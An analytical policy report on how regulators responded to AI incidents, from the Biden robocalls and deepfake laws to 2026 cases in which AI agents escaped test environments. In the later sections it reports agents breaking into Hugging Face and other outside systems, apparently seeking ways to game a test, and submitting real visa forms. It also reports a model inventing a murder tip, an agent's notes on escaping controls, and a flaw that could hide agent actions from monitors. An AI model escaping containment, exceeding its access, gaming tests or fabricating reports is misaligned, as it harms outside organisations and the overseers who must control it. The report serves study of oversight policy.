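A regulator can also respond to an incident by applying an old law to a new technology. On January 21, 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls that faked President Biden's voice. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, announced that a 1991 law covered calls with AI-generated voices. Governments also made new rules after sexual deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos of real people) and after a chatbot's answer about India's prime minister.

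Most of these incidents, including the faked calls, harmed people without killing anyone, so they were not near-misses. The cases show how quickly governments can make rules about AI after non-fatal harm, but they provide little evidence of what governments do after a near-miss.

### The faked Biden calls

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) shows that the calls were cheap and easy to arrange. On the morning of January 20, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI voice software. He had two versions of the recording a little over an hour later, and Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. Kramer gave a calling company a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to display the phone number of a local Democrat who was running a campaign for Biden and knew nothing about the calls. By 7:12 the next evening, the company had made 9,581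 calls, which urged people to skip the primary two days later and save their votes for November.

The FCC was already considering AI voices when this happened:

- **November 16, 2023:** it opened an inquiry and wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 law.
- **January 16, 2024:** attorneys general from 26 states asked it to confirm that view.
- **January 21:** Kramer's calls went out.
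- **About a week later:** the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed a ruling.
- **February 2:** the commissioners adopted it unanimously.
- **February 8:** the FCC released it, and it took effect the same day.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires callers to have the recipient's consent before using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the commissioners reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because nobody is speaking the words. A federal appeals court had described the law in similar terms in 2023, and nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed the conclusion. Callers who have consent can still use AI voices, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out. The ruling's main practical effect was to give state attorneys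 general firmer grounds for suing callers who lack it.

Kramer later compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws, and claimed that the rules would never have changed without him. The dates do not support this claim, because the FCC had published its view of the law two months before the calls. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), thought that the chair was responding to both the calls and the attorneys general. The calls probably made the ruling come sooner without changing its content.

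The FCC did not need the ruling to punish Kramer either. It fined him $6 million under a law of 2009 against displaying a false phone number in order to defraud or cause harm. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the agency did not accuse him of breaking the 1991 law. If he had hired a human impressionist and used the same false number, he would have committed the same violation. The faked voice affected only the size of the fine. The FCC checked a sample of 3,000 calls, started from $1,000 for each and doubled the amount, partly because of the misuse of AI:

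3,000 × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000

Applying the same rate to all 9,581 calls would have produced a fine of more than $19 million.

Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the telephone network, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC first sought, according to WBUR (2024). It also had to check its customers more carefully and follow strict rules on verifying their caller ID numbers. These conditions may do more than the fine to prevent similar calls, because a carrier can stop a caller regulators have not yet identified.

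Kramer never answered the FCC's notice of the proposed fine. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all the state charges, although he admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had been charged with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to the Associated Press's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Kramer had argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. After the verdict he said he would not pay the FCC's fine. The quick ruling therefore did not lead to quick or certain punishment.

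### Sexual deepfakes in the United States and South Korea

Three days after the New Hampshire calls, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. In October 2023, boys in New Jersey and Texas had already used AI tools to turn photographs of girls at their schools into nude pictures. The family of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, spent months trying to get the pictures of her off Snapchat, which removed them after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

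Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. Swift's fame had drawn attention to the problem, but the schoolgirls and their families did most of the campaigning for the bill. The Senate passed it that December without objection, but the House did not vote before the session ended, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it. Congress passed it on April 28, 2025, and President Trump signed it on May 19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The House vote was 409 to 2, but the law still came almost 16 months after the Swift images.

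The act has two parts. The first, which took effect immediately, makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent. For a fake image of an adult, National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains that prosecutors must prove several things:

- A reasonable viewer could not tell the image from a real one.
- The person shown did not consent to its publication.
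- The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in public or commercially.
- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- Publishing it caused harm, or the publisher meant it to.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

The second part applies to platforms, which had a year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to remove an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim or a representative must sign the request, identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and provide contact details. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces this part. Fines can reach $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

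Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty. On the day of the deadline the agency opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026), and by the next day it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites (Newsroom America, 2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) adds that the agency is investigating violations. In September the FTC was still publicising the complaints site in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Letters and a complaints site can make platforms set up a removal process, but only investigations of ignored requests will show whether the process works.

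South Korea moved much faster. In late August 2024, journalists reported that groups on the messaging service Telegram were sharing sexual deepfakes of students, teachers and soldiers, with some groups devoted to particular schools. About a month later, on September 26, the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or knowingly watch such deepfakes, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. It also raised the maximum sentence for making them from five years to seven, and prosecutors no longer had to prove that the maker meant to distribute them.

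South Korea's assembly could act within a month because it only had to widen an existing offence. The country had made sexual deepfakes a crime in 2020, after an earlier scandal involving sexual blackmail on Telegram. The US Congress had to create a national crime and a new duty for platforms, although nearly every state already banned sharing real intimate pictures without consent.

The South Korean law also applies to viewers, whereas the American one applies to publishers and platforms. South Korean police caught 682 suspects in deepfake sex crimes in 2024, and 548 of them were teenagers. Longer prison sentences may deter few of these offenders if they do not expect anyone to treat a cruel joke as a serious crime, so the law's effect probably depends on what schools tell students.

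### The Grok images and the European ban

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok published the results on X, where the people shown and their friends could see them. Some of the pictures sexualised children. The same company owned the tool and the platform, whereas in the school cases a boy had made a picture with one company's tool and spread it through another company's service.

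X first limited Grok's image tools to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. British and European regulators opened investigations under existing online safety laws. In the United States, the requirement to remove such images within 48 hours would not take effect for another four months.

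The European Union then banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed a bill to change the EU AI Act, mainly to simplify it and postpone some of its duties. The European Parliament and the member states added the ban to this bill after the Grok images appeared, which was almost certainly faster than passing a separate one. The changes entered into force on July 27, 2026, less than seven months after the outcry began, and the ban applies from December 2.

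The ban is not retroactive, so investigators could not use it against anything Grok produced in January. The ban's first real test will be whether regulators treat a general chatbot with weak safeguards the same way as an app designed only to digitally undress people.

### India's permission requirement

India acted fastest, and its rule lasted the shortest time. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way. On February 23, a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. On March 1, the technology ministry told platforms in an advisory to get government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to the public.

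Founders and investors objected that the requirement would cripple Indian start-ups. The minister replied that it applied only to large platforms, although the advisory did not say so. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to warn users that such models could be unreliable.

Gemini's answer embarrassed the government but injured nobody and came nowhere near causing a disaster, so it was neither an accident nor a near-miss. The advisory only set out how the ministry interpreted existing law, and lawyers doubted that the law allowed the ministry to demand permission in advance. No company was punished under the requirement during the two weeks it lasted. India did not adopt binding rules on labelling AI-generated content until February 2026.

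### Why some of the rules came quickly

| Incident | Time until a rule | Legal instrument | What already existed | Enforcement by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked Biden calls | 18 days | FCC ruling under a 1991 law | The law and an open inquiry | $6 million fine and $1 million settlement, both on other grounds |
| Taylor Swift images | Almost 16 months | New national law | State laws on real images | Warning letters and investigations by the FTC |
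| South Korean Telegram groups | About a month | Amended criminal law | An offence dating from 2020 | Arrests, mostly of teenagers |
| Grok images | Under 7 months | Amended EU AI Act | A bill on other changes to the act | None before December 2, 2026, when the ban applies |
| Gemini's answer about Modi | 7 days | Advisory | General internet law | None; replaced after 14 days |

The difference in speed seems to depend mostly on whether a relevant law already existed. The FCC only had to interpret two words in a statute, and the South Korean assembly only had to widen an existing offence. Although Congress agreed almost unanimously on sexual deepfakes, it needed more than a year because it was writing new law.

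Legislators' work was also easier because the wrongs were familiar. Impersonation, fraud and sexual humiliation are much older than AI, so legislators did not have to settle disputes about how the technology might develop. They could also hear from victims, whereas an engineer who reports that a model almost did something dangerous has no comparable witness. Berry could describe what had happened to her and how long the pictures had stayed online, and the local Democrat whose phone number Kramer spoofed had spent an evening and the next day dealing with confused voters.

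Few influential people wanted to defend the conduct. Several of the largest platforms endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and telephone companies asked the FCC for the ruling it issued. India's permission requirement would have delayed a whole industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong, and the government dropped it as soon as companies complained.

These advantages occurred in the same cases, so no one can say how much each contributed. Rules on companion chatbots, by contrast, followed deaths. California passed its law in 2025 after teenagers who had confided in chatbots died by suicide.

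### What the rules left untouched

Most of the rules govern how people use AI output. The FCC's ruling covers telephone calls, so it would not have applied if Kramer had posted his recording on a website. It also does not require voice-cloning companies to check whether customers have permission to copy a voice. The FCC later proposed requiring callers to disclose any AI-generated voice at the start of a call.

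The TAKE IT DOWN Act also does not regulate the tools used to make fake nudes. A boy who makes one of a classmate and keeps it on his phone has not broken the act's ban on publication. Platforms only have to search for identical copies of a reported picture, so the victim may have to send another removal request if others spread an altered version. The act depends on victims finding the pictures, which is difficult when people share them in private groups.

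The European ban goes further because it applies to the systems themselves. But it covers only one kind of misuse, and a company can comply by blocking certain images without changing how it tests its models for other dangers. Duties to report AI incidents come from separate laws. Apart from India's short-lived requirement, none of these responses required companies to show that a new model was safe before releasing it.

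### Objections about free speech and overreach

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty would lead platforms to delete lawful material. The incentives support this concern. Suppose that a platform doubts a request and thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is valid. If the FTC fined every violation at the maximum rate, refusing the request would cost the platform an average of

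0.01 × $53,088 ≈ $531

Even if the FTC pursued only one violation in 20, the average penalty would be about $27 per violation, and deleting a single picture costs a platform almost nothing. A platform with thousands of requests and 48 hours to answer each will have an incentive to grant them all. Journalists, artists and people who publish lawful pornography could lose material as a result.

Supporters can answer that the duty covers only images that show nudity or sexual content, so an ordinary swimsuit photograph would probably not qualify. Someone who wants to suppress a critical article would have to sign a statement about an intimate image that does not exist. A longer deadline would also harm victims, as the Swift images were viewed tens of millions of times in less than a day. But the act does not give the person who posted an image a right to challenge its removal. Adding that right,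 along with a penalty for knowingly false requests, would answer much of the objection without slowing removal.

The FCC avoided this problem because its ruling requires consent for any call that uses an artificial voice, regardless of what the message says. The rule covers dental appointment reminders as well as lies about elections. Laws that restrict political speech based on its content have done worse in court. In September 2024 California banned certain deceptive deepfakes about elections, and about two weeks later a federal judge blocked most of the law on free-speech grounds.

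Bans on tools raise a harder question, since the same software can make lawful and unlawful pictures. Minnesota has passed a law against "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a writer on internet law who has no sympathy for xAI or for such apps, argues that the state drafted its ban far too broadly. He thinks a badly written law lets the company present itself as a defender of free speech. His argument leaves room for a narrower law against tools whose makers intend them for abuse or refuse to take reasonable precautions. Legislators in a hurry are more likely to write the broader kind of ban, and if a court strikes it down, victims are no better protected than before.

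## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and what changed

The incidents of 2024 and 2025 mostly involved people who used AI tools to deceive or humiliate others. The 2026 incidents involved AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser. Agents that companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. Nobody died, and the best-documented case did limited damage. Companies paused some of their work, officials opened investigations and legislators wrote bills. By the start of December, none of this had produced a new US federal law. The closest measure was a White House demand for incident reports, with no stated penalty for refusing.

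### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets inside a closed test environment, but many got out onto the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) gives the same figures from a lawsuit the state filed in November.

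The agents ran mainly on a research model with reduced safeguards. Developers have a reason to test models this way, because they can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But since the model's own restraints are weaker, the test environment has to contain it.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on July 16. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and the activity inside its systems lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it, and it made its own announcement on July 21, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

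The known harm was small. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data. Its investigators think the agents were looking for material that would help them pass the test without solving it, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Either way, the harm stayed small largely because of what the agents were looking for. Agents with the same access and a different aim might have copied private data or altered models that other companies download.

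The intrusion was a non-fatal accident, and probably also a near-miss, by the definitions used for aviation and nuclear power. AI has no accepted equivalent of the NRC's plant models, so it is hard to judge how close the intrusion came to a worse accident.

### Incidents before and after July

At least two earlier intrusions were also linked to OpenAI's agents. In May an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public registry of code, to stop accepting new users. Independent researchers later attributed it to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One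 of the targeted sites held health information.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further, alleging that in the weeks before the July attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. No court has tested this claim. If it is right, the Hugging Face intrusion, like the accident at Three Mile Island, had precursors that people could have acted on but did not.

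At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It then searched the records of other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. By October it had found no further cases as serious, but some milder ones, which PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) describes. One model could not use a practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Another came across a Philadelphia website asking for information about an unsolved murder, invented a sighting near the crime scene and sent it in.

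| Event | Who found it | Time until disclosure | Known harm | Worse outcome that was plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | 3 days after the activity ended; 8 days for OpenAI | Access to five datasets | Theft of customers' data, or altered models |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic models, from April | Anthropic | Up to nearly 4 months | Unauthorised access | Lasting damage to the organisations' systems |
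| Australian government websites, June | OpenAI or outsiders, after the July attack | Public by the autumn | Access to non-public data | Exposure of health records |
| Invented murder tip, July 18 | Anthropic, on September 28 | 81 days until it told the police | None, because a spam filter caught the tip | Wasted police work, or suspicion of an innocent person |
| US visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | Anthropic | More than 4 months for the May form | None, because officials processed none of them | False records in a government system |

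The last column contains judgements rather than calculated values. PJ Media dates the 19 visa applications to August 2025, which would make that delay more than a year. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) gives only the month.

Hugging Face had its own staff and records to detect a break-in. Nobody who received the invented tip or the visa forms raised an alarm, so both incidents would probably have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not searched for them. Companies that search carefully therefore end up with worse public records than companies that do not, and pilots' reports to NASA are subject to the same bias.

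The total is uncertain for the same reason. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says the company had publicly reported only 27 cases when the lawsuit was filed. These figures are OpenAI's own counts of lost control, not of successful attacks. Counting by organisation gives a different total, because OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

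### Pauses that OpenAI ended itself

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, published in September, the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28.

Less than a month later, on September 20, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for two hours until staff stepped in. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

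OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found several ways onto the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. They also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February but had not released a new version, because nobody then knew that the error affected security.

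OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it used, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

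OpenAI set its own condition for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met that condition, unlike Boeing during the 787 grounding. The pause produced repairs, and tighter limits on internet access may last, but no outside body can require OpenAI to keep them.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because he feared that a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as coming from "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

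OpenAI also changed how it reports incidents. On September 16 it published a framework saying it would lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", as quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Two months later, California complained that most of the 80 cases were still not public. This suggests that either the framework left much to OpenAI's discretion or the company had not yet worked through the older cases.

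### The White House demand for reports

Before October, the Trump administration relied mainly on voluntary measures. A June 2 executive order told agencies to set up a framework for developers to let the government examine advanced models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order ruled out using that framework to require licences or permission. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that the White House accord leading AI companies signed on September 29 was also voluntary.

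The administration could act forcefully. In June it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, but this happened before the Hugging Face intrusion and so could not have been a response to it.

In mid-September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general duty in American law for developers to tell the public about dangerous behaviour by their models. That seemed to change on October 9, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force led by the director of national intelligence, responded with a statement that it was "not optional" for companies to disclose incidents at once, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repetition. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo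 and Fried, 2026) first reported the statement.

The task force's statement has a clearer link to a particular event than any other response in 2026. It came as quickly as the FAA's order to ground the 737 MAX 9, but that order was legally binding. Aydogan notes that the task force named no penalties or means of enforcement. In that respect, the statement is more like India's short-lived March 2024 advisory on untested models. It would become a full reform if an agency wrote it into regulation or Congress wrote it into law.

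Oddly, 20 unprocessed visa forms drew a firmer demand than an attack by hundreds of agents. This may be because the forms reached the government's own systems. It may also be because the task force, which did not exist in July and was only days old in October, was looking for a first case.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Officials with legal powers began by securing evidence. By August 4 the attorneys general of 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In September members of a Senate subcommittee sent Altman written questions (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).

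The subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Its chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, told Liu that Altman had declined to appear (*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their agents cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing laws might allow some claims.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, use consumer protection rules, or write new law. The Act was written for people who enter a computer intentionally, so when an agent breaks in during a test, its developer can argue that nobody intended it.

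Two lawsuits take other approaches. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI under California's own computer-access law. The group is seeking a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

On November 16, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over the attacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, which would break the state's unfair competition law. He also argues that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or many people. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

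The fines would matter less than the court order Bonta wants. He is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by OpenAI's two named entities, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count differently, for example by the number of people misled, and reach a much larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would be binding, but only on OpenAI. Other developers would have to obey it only if courts reached the same result in cases against them.

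### Bills and state laws

Several measures that look like answers to the intrusions were under way before July.

| Measure | Was it moving before July 2026? | Position at the start of December | Would it reach an intrusion during an internal test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in force since January | In force | Only through its clause on deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as California |
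| FRONTIER Act (House) | Yes, as part of a draft from June | Under revision | Probably, since it covers internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Introduced July 23 | In committee | Doubtful |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate) | No, announced October 1 | Not passed | Yes, this is its purpose |
| American AI Security Act (House) | No, announced September 18 | In committee | No, it reviews models before release |

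Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement, but they had probably written most of it before they knew of the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Developers would have 15 days to report such an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers systems offered to customers. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, and a bill written in response would probably have covered such a case.

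The FRONTIER Act has a similar history. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on the same day, and *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to their earlier, broader Great American AI Act. It would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or internal use if the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. An intrusion that exposed five datasets would probably not meet that standard.

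Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in Congress over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. One obstacle was disagreement over whether federal law should override state laws, which also held up oil spill legislation before the Exxon Valdez. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports. Trahan now wants it to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

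Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft legislation. It would let the government ask a federal judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. No known intrusion from 2026 would meet that threshold. The draft would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

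The intrusions have affected proposed bills more clearly than enacted laws. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day after the Senate hearing. It would make developers, and businesses that use agents, civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack something. Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting. A third bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would support voluntary reports of flaws. Of the three, it is the most similar to the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for aviation.

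In November more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to look into the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress. Its members would rely on their contacts in industry and government, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The NTSB, by contrast, has professional investigators and can demand evidence.

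States have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on advanced AI by October, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws were settled before the Hugging Face attack. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but this requirement resembles long-standing proposals for AI oversight more than a response to the summer's events. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that California published recommendations for further laws on November 18, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The intrusions may have influenced these recommendations, which are not yet rules.

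The elections of November 3 may matter more than any of the bills. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in an exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so voters may have been as angry about electricity bills as they were afraid of escaped agents. Trump can still veto what the new Congress passes. Lieu wants the current Congress to pass his bill first, and if it doesn't by January 3, he will have to reintroduce it.

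## Arguments over whether AI near-misses can move policy

For years before the agent intrusions of 2026, researchers and campaigners argued whether such events could change policy. They call an event a "warning shot" if it stops short of catastrophe but makes a larger future danger credible to the public and governments. The term can include an alarming laboratory result that put nobody at risk, but not a near-miss that a company keeps secret.

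### The hope that a concrete event will persuade people

A break-in with dates, victims and records is more concrete than a forecast that AI might escape human control, which people have never seen happen. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot", according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety company Apollo Research, said it should make people take the loss of control over AI seriously, according to the Swedish outlet Dagens PS in *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren*.

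Some people think that even minor events could be enough to change policy, because an AI catastrophe could kill politicians along with everyone else. They argue that once politicians understand this, they will treat AI like the threat of war. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one, but the United States responded to the fear of a German bomb by building its own first.

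Polls give only weak evidence that the intrusions changed people's minds. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It found that 89% of American adults already wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. The intrusion could hardly have raised these figures much.

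Later polls point towards more concern, but none isolates the effect of the intrusions:

- The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.
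- The share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found. Much else happened in that time, including disputes over jobs and data centres.
- In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats held this view, but only about half of Republicans.

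The messaging firm Engagious tested arguments for AI safety rules on groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one message worked with men and women on both sides. It began with present problems such as lost jobs, moved to the Hugging Face intrusion and ended with future catastrophes. The intrusion was one part of the message, so the test cannot show how much it contributed. A survey that described the intrusion to a random half of its respondents would give better evidence of its effect.

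Most Americans favoured AI safety rules before July, so a lack of public support did not hold Congress back. An incident could still matter by making voters care more about a view they already hold. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found conflicting preferences, with most Americans wanting to slow AI down but also wanting the United States to develop it faster than China.

### Conditions for an international agreement

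A more cautious view is that a warning leads to an agreement between countries only if several conditions already exist. The main evidence is the Chernobyl reactor disaster of April 1986. Fallout spread across Europe, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it before Moscow admitted the accident. Within five months, countries completed two treaties, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Three Mile Island had led to no treaty, because the harm stayed in the United States and American regulators could correct the failings themselves.

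| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | AI agent intrusions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An institution that can bring countries together | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which the Soviet Union already belonged | No AI body with comparable expertise and membership |
| A clear cause | Fallout from one Soviet reactor | Clear at Hugging Face once OpenAI took responsibility |
| Harm across borders | Contamination in much of Europe | Limited, though California alleges that agents also entered Australian government sites |
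| Shared interests | Every country wanted early warning of fallout | Washington fears falling behind China |
| A remedy ready to adopt | IAEA staff who could draft treaties at once | National bills and researchers' proposals for treaties |

Chernobyl killed people, so the hole in the ozone layer is a closer parallel to a near-miss. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later countries agreed to limit the chemicals. By then a United Nations agency had prepared the legal framework, and the manufacturer DuPont had developed substitutes that it could sell.

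These conditions come from a few famous cases, which are then used as evidence for them. Other cases fit less well. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, perhaps because the main treaties already existed. The hotline of 1963 followed a crisis that had done little physical harm. Two frightened rivals may need less harm to prompt an agreement than a large group of countries does.

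Shared interests are probably the hardest condition to meet. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after Hiroshima to put atomic energy under international control, and one concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. If so, even the destruction of a city did not give the two governments a common interest in international control.

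### The sceptical case

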